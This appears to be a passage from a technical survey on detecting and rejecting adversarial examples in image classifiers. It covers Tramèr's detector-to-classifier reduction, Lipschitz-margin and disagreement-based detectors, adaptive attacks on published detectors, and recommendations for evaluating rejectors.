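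On the ordinary adversarially trained network, CPR's robust accuracy with detection was 60.7% against AutoAttack, which ignores the search. The attack above lowered it to 57.4%, and all attacks combined to 56.7%. A better approximation of the gradient might lower it further.

To force refusals, other attacks lower the classifier's confidence or look for images whose label changes during the search. These attacks expose a weakness on MNIST, where the consistency radius was 0.1 and the training budget 0.3. With no penalty for refusal, CPR had a loss of 3.9% at that budget and confidence-based rejection had 8.4%. With the straight-line ramp, CPR's loss was 29.5% and confidence-based rejection's was 11.7%. An attacker using the full budget could force a refusal or an error on at least 87.7% of digits, although the network alone classified 84.7% of them correctly under attack.

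The theorem also explains this. A guarantee against refusals at 0.3 requires a network that is robust at 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and this network failed on every digit at 0.4. CPR did so well against attacks of size 0.4 when refusals were not penalized because accepted errors then depend on robustness at 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, where the network was strong.

CPR fell below the expected minimum in one case, the MNIST network trained with TRADES. That network had 89.3% robust accuracy at 0.3, so CPR's robust accuracy with detection at 0.4 should have been at least as high, but it was 86.7%. Either the 20-step search missed some label changes, or AutoAttack overestimated the network's robustness at 0.3.

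### Tramèr's reduction in both directions

The best radius depends on how large a change the system has to tolerate. Setting s = (1 − α)ε/2 makes both distances in the theorem equal to (1 + α)ε/2. For α = 1/2, as in the example above, the radius is a quarter of the budget and the required margin is three quarters. For α = 0, where any perturbed input may be refused, the radius and the required margin are both half the budget.

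The case α = 0 is the direction of Tramèr's theorem that turns a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any input within ε/2 of a point that the classifier labels differently. Searching exactly for such a point is far too slow for a neural network, so CPR uses PGD instead.

The detector also rejects every clean image that lies this close to the boundary. In Laidlaw and Feizi's experiment, an adversarially trained classifier that abstained on inputs within 4/255 of the boundary rejected 30.1% of clean images.

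The opposite conversion, from a detector robust at ε to a classifier robust at ε/2, requires an equally impractical search. Tramèr argues that the computation required doesn't make surprising claims about detectors much easier to believe.

The construction uses the finished detector unchanged and needs no more training data. A lack of data, rather than computation, seemed to limit robust classifiers, since adversarial training could already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images. Developers have since raised robust accuracy by using more data and much more computation, but they used that computation for training, whereas this classifier would use it for a search at test time.

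To apply the theorem to published detectors, Tramèr needed their robust accuracy with detection, which few papers report. He used a lower bound instead:

$$1-(\text{clean error}+\text{false alarms}+\text{missed attacks}).$$

For Raghuram and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10, these are 5%, 20% and 19%, so the claim amounts to at least 56%. The table compares such claims with his best baseline classifier at half the budget. It includes detectors described above.

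| Detector | Test | Implied claim, at least | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, ℓ2 budget 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Gaussian model, one covariance | CIFAR-10, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Adversarially trained detectors | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Raghuram and colleagues' detector | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
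| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, ℓ2 budget 1.0 | 67% | 54% |

Most of the 14 papers he checked had tested only fixed attacks, which explains many of the excessive claims. Raghuram and colleagues did use adaptive attacks, but on MNIST they allowed an ℓ2 budget of 8.9. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could replace one digit with another. If a detector still performs well in such a test, the attack was probably weak.

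Mathematical guarantees prevent a defence's robustness from being overestimated, and results for defences with such guarantees closely match the factor of two between detector and classifier budgets. In Tramèr's comparison, the best certified classifier reached 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. At twice those budgets, they reached 33% and 32%.

### A detector behind a standardly trained network

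The reduction applies however the classifier was trained, so a robust detector behind a standardly trained network would also yield a robust classifier at half the budget. The detector would have to supply almost all of this robustness, because the network on its own fails on nearly every attacked image. The difficulty of robust classification therefore shifts to building the detector.

The construction that starts from a classifier doesn't help here, because on a standardly trained network with a budget of 8/255 it would refuse nearly every clean image. It refuses any image that has a differently labelled neighbour within 4/255, and nearly all clean images have one. An adversarially trained network already has the margins this construction needs.

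These conclusions apply to strong attacks that can change an input only by a limited distance. They don't cover attackers who replace a patch of the image, for example, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not satisfy the triangle inequality, which the proof requires. They also aren't evidence against a detector meant only for weak or careless attackers.

### Lipschitz-margin detection

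The October 2026 paper on Lipschitz margins reports that adversarial training makes attacks easier to detect. Pang and colleagues found that feature-based detectors do badly on adversarially trained networks, but the two papers measure different things, so their findings don't necessarily conflict.

The Lipschitz-margin paper starts from the score gap q(x), the difference between the highest class score and the second highest. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves its scores by more than Ld. Suppose an ℓ2 perturbation δ changes the label of x from "cat" to "dog", giving an attacked image x̂. On x, "cat" leads "dog" by at least q(x). On x̂, "dog" leads "cat" by at least q(x̂). The difference between the two scores has therefore changed by at least q(x) + q(x̂), and the Lipschitz constant limits this change:

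$$q(x)+q(\hat x)\ \le\ \sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|.$$

The operator doesn't know q(x) but knows it can't be negative. Every successful attack within a budget ε must therefore have a score gap of at most √2·Lε, so a detector that rejects all inputs with a gap that small will catch every such attack.

This guarantee needs a known and fairly small L, which ordinary networks don't have. On SortNet, a network built to have L = 1, the detector caught all successful attacks on CIFAR-10, but it refused 10.5% of clean images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95.0% at 1.0. The paper's comparison rule, which refuses images whose certified radius in SortNet is below the budget, refused 59.0% of clean images at 0.3. The two rules are the same by the paper's formulas, so the gap must come from a different constant or another difference in the set-up.

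### What the detector does on ordinary networks

For ordinary networks, the paper estimates L from the incoming image z. It runs an attack on z within the budget, which ends at a point z′, and stops early if the label changes. Let q(z′) be the lead that z's predicted label still has at z′, which is negative if another label has overtaken it. The simpler of the paper's two detectors uses the estimate

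$$L'=\frac{q(z)-q(z')}{\sqrt2\,\max(\|z-z'\|,\varepsilon)}$$

and refuses z if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2·L′ε. Since z′ is never further than ε from z, the maximum in the denominator is always ε. The right-hand side is then q(z) − q(z′), and the whole condition reduces to q(z′) ≤ 0. The estimate of L has cancelled out. The detector refuses an input exactly when the search finds a point where another label scores at least as high, so it is a consistency check like CPR, with the radius set to the attacker's full budget.

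The detector catches nearly every successful attack on any network because there is always a differently labelled input for its search to find within ε of the attacked image, namely the clean original. Networks differ mainly in how many clean images the detector rejects. The table gives the paper's results for a VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

| ℓ2 budget | Standard: attacks caught | Standard: clean images refused | Adversarial: attacks caught | Adversarial: clean images refused |
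|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100.0% | 15.3% | 92.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 29.5% | 94.9% | 7.0% |
| 0.3 | 100.0% | 74.8% | 97.0% | 18.0% |
| 0.5 | 100.0% | 92.7% | 98.4% | 29.8% |

A more elaborate detector, which also moves to a nearby point with a large score gap, caught at least 99% of attacks on the adversarially trained network. Its false alarm rate at 0.5 fell from 93.6% to 32.2%.

The fall in false alarms follows almost directly from what adversarial training does. A clean image causes a false alarm if an attack within the budget can change its label, and adversarial training makes such attacks harder. The improvement is real, but it comes from wider margins, so it isn't evidence about traces of tampering.

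### Whether this conflicts with the failure of feature-based detectors

The Lipschitz-margin paper counts a perturbed image as a positive only if the attack changed the prediction. Its negatives are clean images, including those the classifier mislabels. Perturbed images that the classifier still labels correctly count as neither. Even on the standardly trained VGG16, the attack used in the main tests succeeded on only 8.9% of images at a budget of 0.05 and 20.3% at 0.1, so the detection rates leave out most perturbed images.

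Pang and colleagues tested a different task, separating right from wrong predictions when all the images are attacked or all are clean. A detector can do well on one task and badly on the other. The signals also differ, since kernel density and the Gaussian models compare an image's features with those of training images, while the consistency check tests whether a small change can alter the label. Adversarial training can both disturb the features and widen the margins, so the results don't conflict.

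A detector with a radius equal to the full budget would do badly on the omitted images. If an image's margin is between one and two budgets, no allowed perturbation can change its correct label, but an attacker can still push it close enough to the boundary that the detector refuses it. By the theorem above, guaranteeing that this can't happen at 8/255 requires robustness at 16/255, where Chen and colleagues' ordinary adversarially trained network had only 10.8% accuracy.

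Robust accuracy with detection wouldn't improve either. With a perfect search, the system accepts a clean image only if no attack within the budget can change its label, and the classifier was already robust on those images. The full-budget radius suits an operator who wants to catch every successful attack and can tolerate many refusals. With CPR's smaller radius, the system answers more often but catches fewer of those attacks.

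The search is also easier to evade than the guarantee suggests. On a standard ImageNet network, an adaptive attack looked for errors with the largest possible score gap. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, it reduced the share of successful attacks that the simpler detector caught from 99.5% to 87.4%. The clean original is always within the search's reach, so each miss is a failure of the ten-step search. Unlike Chen and colleagues' attack on CPR, this attack didn't target the search directly, so a stronger one might evade the detector more often.

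### Disagreement between two models

An operator can also run two classifiers on the same input and reject it when their labels differ. An attacker must make both classifiers give the same wrong label to get an error accepted, so this check protects against accepted errors at least as well as the more robust classifier does alone. However, the attacker can force a rejection by fooling only one of them, so the check resists forced rejections no better than the less robust classifier does.

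A system could combine Pang and colleagues' two ResNet-18 networks, one standardly and one adversarially trained, and answer only when they agree. If no attack is stronger than PGD-10, the adversarially trained network is right on 53.58% of the attacked images, so the system can't accept an error on these. The standardly trained network mislabels 4.64% of clean images, which the system may refuse even without an attack. Robust accuracy with detection is therefore at least 48.9%. It could be considerably higher, because an attack that fools both networks may lead them to different labels. Standard robust accuracy, however, is at most 0.22%, because fooling the standardly trained network is enough to prevent a correct answer.

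On clean images, the same pair would accept wrong answers on at most 4.64% of inputs, compared with 17.33% for the adversarially trained network alone. But the standardly trained network alone already has a 4.64% error rate and never rejects an input, so requiring agreement is worthwhile only if attacks are a real concern.

The second model also has to be accurate on clean images. In one test in the Lipschitz-margin paper, the second model is a smoothed version of the first. It classifies hundreds of copies of the image with random noise added and takes a majority vote. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.05, a detector that combined disagreement between the two models with a certified radius caught 93.5% of successful attacks on the standardly trained VGG16, but rejected 93.2% of clean images. The network had never seen such noise in training, so its smoothed version probably mislabelled most images. With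 a network trained on noisy images, the detector caught 91.5% of attacks and rejected 27.2% of clean images.

The paper describes this detector as refusing an input only if the models disagree and the certified radius is too small. That rule can't have produced the results, because the detector refused more clean images on the standardly trained network than the 46.0% refused by the radius test alone, and adding a condition can't increase refusals. The detector probably refused on disagreement alone or on either condition.

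There is little evidence that disagreement signals errors on adversarially trained classifiers. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report no results for their verifier on such a classifier. Yun and colleagues do report such results for their detector, which looks for inconsistencies within a single network, but under an adaptive attack it flagged correct answers more often than errors.

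## How to test a rejector on each kind of model

When Yun and colleagues measure a system's robust accuracy, they count it as a success if the system rejects an attacked image that the classifier labeled correctly. A rejector can score well on such a measure without being good at finding errors. Its score also depends heavily on which images the evaluator includes.

### Choosing the test images

An evaluator can test on any combination of clean images, perturbed images that the classifier still labels correctly, and successful adversarial examples. The table shows how much this choice changes the AUC of a perfect perturbation detector on the adversarially trained ResNet-18 that Pang and colleagues attacked with PGD-10. The AUCs measure how well the detector finds the classifier's errors, and they follow from the published accuracies.

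| Images in the test | Right answers | Errors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed images only | 5,358 | 4,642 | 0.50 |
| All clean and all perturbed images | 13,625 | 6,375 | 0.67 |
| All clean images and the successful attacks | 8,267 | 6,375 | 0.86 |
| Correctly classified clean images and the successful attacks | 8,267 | 4,642 | 1.00 |
| Successful attacks, with the clean original in place of each failed one | 5,358 | 4,642 | 1.00 |

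The detector and the network are the same in every row. In the last two rows, every altered image is an error and every clean image is a right answer, so "perturbed" and "wrong" mean the same thing again, as they nearly do on a standardly trained network. The network can still label more than half of the perturbed images correctly, but the test no longer contains those images. (The last row assumes that the attack also alters images the network mislabels from the start. If it skips them, the AUC is 0.81.)

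Leaving out failed attacks does little harm on a standardly trained network. Between 96% and 100% of Vashagh and Razavi-Far's attacks succeeded, so keeping only the successful ones removed at most 4% of the images. An evaluator who filters out failed attacks should report how many images the filter removed and how many of those removed images the rejector refuses.

### Why the AutoAttack result looks so good

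AutoAttack makes the substitution in the last row of the table. Pang and colleagues ran it on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with rectified confidence as the rejector. The last column below is calculated by assuming that the rejector rejected exactly 5% of the correct predictions.

| Test | Accuracy before rejection | TPR-95 accuracy | Errors rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 48.62% | 84.32% | 83% |
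| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | 25.20% | 70.99% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-10 | 54.40% | 58.39% | 19% |

On CIFAR-10, the rejector appears to catch 83% of errors in one test and 19% in the other. Under PGD-10, it would have caught only about 32% of the errors even if it had rejected 20% of the correct answers.

The gain of 36 points under AutoAttack can't be compared with the gain of four points under PGD-10, because PGD-10 alters every image, while AutoAttack's output leaves every image that the network still classifies correctly unaltered. The network usually has higher confidence on clean images than on perturbed ones. The correctly classified images in AutoAttack's output also withstood four attacks, so the network is probably more confident on them than on most clean images. A threshold can then reject most of the altered images and lose few right answers. Under PGD-10, the alterations lower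 the network's confidence in many of its right answers too, which makes them harder to separate from the errors.

Pang and colleagues also give no AutoAttack result for a plain confidence threshold or any other rejector. A plain threshold might have gained nearly as much, so the 84.32% is not evidence that the trained rejector is better.

The accuracy before rejection, 48.62%, doesn't have this problem. When AutoAttack fails on an image, the classifier is right on both the original and the altered copy, so accuracy is the same whichever one the test contains. To test a rejector with AutoAttack, an evaluator can therefore keep the altered copy from each failed attack, so that the rejector can no longer gain by telling clean images from altered ones.

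### The attacker's two goals

A forger needs the system to accept a wrong answer, but an attacker who only wants to make the system useless can do so by getting it to refuse right answers.

On a standardly trained network, forced refusals add almost nothing to the damage a strong attack already does. Under PGD-10, Pang and colleagues' standardly trained ResNet-18 classifies only 22 of 10,000 images correctly, so an attack on the rejector can remove at most 22 correct answers.

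The adversarially trained ResNet-18 still classifies 5,358 images correctly under PGD-10. An attacker who can't change the predicted label of one of these images may still be able to lower the rejector's score until the system rejects it. In the worst case, the attacker could get all 5,358 images rejected, which would remove the main benefit of adversarial training.

Accuracy on accepted inputs can hide this loss. Suppose a system gives 5,358 right answers on 10,000 perturbed images and also accepts 2,000 errors, so its accuracy on accepted inputs is 73%. If a second attack makes it reject every error and all but 1,000 of the right answers, that accuracy rises to 100%, even though users have lost about four fifths of the right answers.

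Most adaptive tests measure only accepted errors. Yun and colleagues count an attack as successful if the classifier mislabels the image and the detector misses it, as do Vashagh and Razavi-Far. Pang and colleagues' adaptive attacks are also designed to fool the classifier and the rejector together. But Chen and colleagues' 2023 tests include attacks meant to force refusals. To test for forced refusals, an evaluator takes images that the classifier labels correctly under attack and searches for changes within the budget that make the system refuse them.

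### What adaptive attacks have found

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, including Metzen and colleagues' detector network. They considered three kinds of attacker. One doesn't know that a detector exists, one knows everything about it, and one knows what kind of detector it is but not its trained parameters.

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than researchers had believed, even against the attacker who didn't know about them. The attacker with full knowledge evaded all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

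One of the ten was the extra "adversarial" class proposed in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of it, and the classifier labelled half of the rest correctly. An attacker who knew about it succeeded every time, with an average ℓ2 change of 2.26, compared with 2.05 on the undefended network. On CIFAR-10, the extra class increased the necessary change by less than 5%.

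Carlini and Wagner also warn that the most obvious attack on a detector often makes it look much more robust than it is. A measurement by Yun and colleagues suggests one reason. For 1,000 successful adversarial examples, they compared the direction that increases the classifier's error with the direction that lowers one of their detector's two scores. The directions opposed each other in 99.8% of cases, with a median cosine of −0.76 (−1 means exactly opposite). An attacker has to find a compromise between the two, and a weak search may fail to find it even when it exists.

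Later re-evaluations reached similar conclusions. In 2021, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues attacked four state-of-the-art detectors in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. Their attacks reduced accuracy to 0%, and the detectors caught none of them. Tramèr writes that re-evaluations completely broke many of the detectors in his survey. One of these re-evaluations was *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which he wrote with Carlini and others.

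Two papers from 2026 show that the problem remains. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four common detection scores on three datasets, aiming each attack at the score under test. The scores were plain confidence, an energy score computed from all the logits, a simplified Mahalanobis distance, and a logistic regression on the network's internal activations. Between 97% and 100% of the successful attacks evaded detection. Vashagh and Razavi-Far proposed a competing detector, so they had an interest in this result, but it agrees with the earlier re-evaluations.

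*TriScore* (2026) reports an adaptive attack on its own detector, which combines an energy score with checks on the decision boundary and on transformed copies of the image. At the threshold used, the detector flags 5% of normal inputs. The table shows the share of inputs that the classifier mislabels and the detector fails to flag, at each weight the attacker gives to evading the detector.

| Network | No weight | Most effective weight | Highest weight tested |
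|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% | 21.6% |

The detector looks fairly effective on Swin-T when the attack puts no weight on evasion, and it looks effective on all four networks at the highest weight, because the attack then focuses too little on fooling the classifier. The failure shows only when the tester tries several weights. The same altered images also evaded standard scores, including plain confidence, at least 99% of the time, although the attack didn't target those scores. The researchers conclude that their detector is not robust to this attack.

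### One detector under several attacks and budgets

When Yun and colleagues tested their detector on a standardly trained ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10, the choice of attack changed the measured robustness by more than 70 points. They defined robustness as the share of images, among those the network labelled correctly before the attack, for which the attacker failed to cause an undetected error. With a budget of 8/255 and a threshold that flags 5% of clean images, robustness was 97.62% against an attack that used only the classifier's outputs and ignored the detector. It was between 20.72% and 23.39% against an attack on the combined score of the classifier and the detector.

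The budget can also change which detector looks better. The next table gives results for the 2021 attack method, with each detector again flagging 5% of clean images. The BEYOND detector compares altered versions of an image using a separate pretrained network, and the DLA detector reads the classifier's hidden layers.

| Detector | Budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255) | Budget of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
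| Yun and colleagues | 75.40% | 33.70% |
| BEYOND | 88.38% | 13.80% |
| DLA | 62.60% | 0.00% |

BEYOND is 13 points better at the smaller budget and 20 points worse at the larger one. The attacks may not have been equally strong if different researchers produced the figures, but testing at only one budget would still have given a misleading ranking.

Yun and colleagues then replaced the classifier with an adversarially trained one and repeated the attack on the combined score. The result rose from 21–23% to over 93%. Much of the increase may come from the classifier, because rejected correct answers count as successes and adversarial training produces many more correct answers under attack.

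A comparison with BEYOND supports the same conclusion. With 25% of clean images flagged, Yun and colleagues' detector scored 44–54% on the standardly trained classifier and BEYOND scored 19%. On the adversarially trained classifier, they scored 94–95% and 93%, so the gap between them almost disappeared, though a third detector scored only 75%. To measure how much a detector contributes on an adversarially trained model, an evaluator needs the classifier's accuracy under the same attack and the number of correct answers the detector rejects.

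Most of these re-evaluations concern detectors for standardly trained classifiers. They show that results from fixed attacks are unreliable, but they don't show that every rejector on an adversarially trained classifier would fail as badly.

### Checking a claim without attacking the detector

One can check a rejector without a new attack by comparing it with the best classifiers at half the perturbation budget, as Tramèr did in a 2022 audit. Twelve of the 14 detectors he audited implied classifiers more robust than the best at the time.

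Some differences were very large. One CIFAR-10 detector's results implied at least 75% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. An ImageNet detector from 2017 implied at least 76% at 5/255, compared with 30% for the best classifier Tramèr used. Of the two detectors that did not exceed the best classifiers, one implied 66%, compared with the classifier's 79%, and the other implied 30%, compared with 55%.

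Either the researchers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in robust classification, or their claims were wrong. Tramèr considers a breakthrough unlikely. None of the papers claims one, and many of the detectors are simple statistical tests on a network's features.

The check can raise suspicion about a claim but can't confirm it. A detector that implies only an ordinary classifier passes, but may still fail under a better attack. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier, for example, passes easily. On CIFAR-10, its classifier mislabels 7% of clean images, the verifier flags 5.6%, and 57.2% of successful attacks get through. Its robust accuracy with detection is therefore at least about 30%, far below the 79% that the best classifier without extra data reached at half the budget in Tramèr's comparison.

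This check works only if evaluators publish the right numbers. Tramèr had to leave out papers that reported only an AUC, because an AUC doesn't determine how many attacks a detector misses at a usable threshold. Yun and colleagues' 93% also needs converting, since it excludes images that the classifier mislabels without an attack. If the adversarially trained classifier had 80% clean accuracy, 93% of the correctly classified images would be about 75% of all images. Subtracting up to 5% for refused clean images leaves a robust accuracy with detection of at least about 70%.

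### Five per cent of which images

Many papers set the threshold at "5%", but they measure that percentage over different sets of images. Pang and colleagues allow the rejector to flag 5% of correctly classified images. Yun and colleagues allow it to flag 5% of all clean images, including misclassified ones. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set a separate threshold for each predicted class, so that the verifier flags about 5% of the clean images in each class.

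The difference is larger on an adversarially trained network because it makes more errors on clean images. If Pang and colleagues' confidence threshold rejected exactly 5% of correctly classified clean images, their accuracies imply that it rejected about 10% of all clean images on the adversarially trained ResNet-18 and 8% on the standardly trained one. Yun and colleagues' rule would have allowed it to reject at most 5% of all clean images on either network. A rejector that may reject more images can catch more errors, so a comparison is fair only if all the rejectors follow the same rule.

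The evaluator should also choose the threshold on images that are not part of the test. Yun and colleagues sort the detector's scores on n clean images from lowest to highest, with high scores being suspicious, and use the score at position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

as the threshold, where α is the share of clean images that the detector may flag. With 99 images and α = 5%, this is the 95th score. On average over possible sets of calibration images, the detector then flags at most 5% of new clean images, provided that these come from the same source.

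In one test, the detector was calibrated on 5,000 images and flagged 5.58% of another 5,000. It could flag far too many clean images when they changed severely. Recalibrating on the new kind of image brought the rate back to between 4.50% and 5.36% in all five cases tested.

### What to report

Every comparison should include plain confidence, which takes almost no computation and is a strong baseline on adversarially trained networks. Pang and colleagues compared it with rectified confidence, a trained rejector, on networks trained with TRADES, using three attacks stronger than ordinary PGD. Rectified confidence improved TPR-95 accuracy over plain confidence by 1.1, 1.0 and 0.6 points. They don't report plain confidence under these attacks for networks with ordinary adversarial training, so readers can't tell whether rectified confidence helped there.

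An evaluator should report the following:

1. The number of right and wrong answers on clean images and on perturbed images, with each of these four counts divided into accepted and refused. Failed attacks belong in the perturbed group, in their altered form.
2. The rule for setting the threshold, the images used to set it, and the share of all clean images that the system refuses.
3. The share of images on which an attacker who knows the rejector can get a wrong answer accepted, and the share on which the attacker can only force a refusal. The second figure is essential for an adversarially trained model. For a standardly trained one under a strong attack, it is enough to show that few right answers remain.
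4. Results at several budgets, including some below and above the one used in training.
5. The same figures for plain confidence on the same classifier, with the same threshold rule and an attack aimed at confidence.
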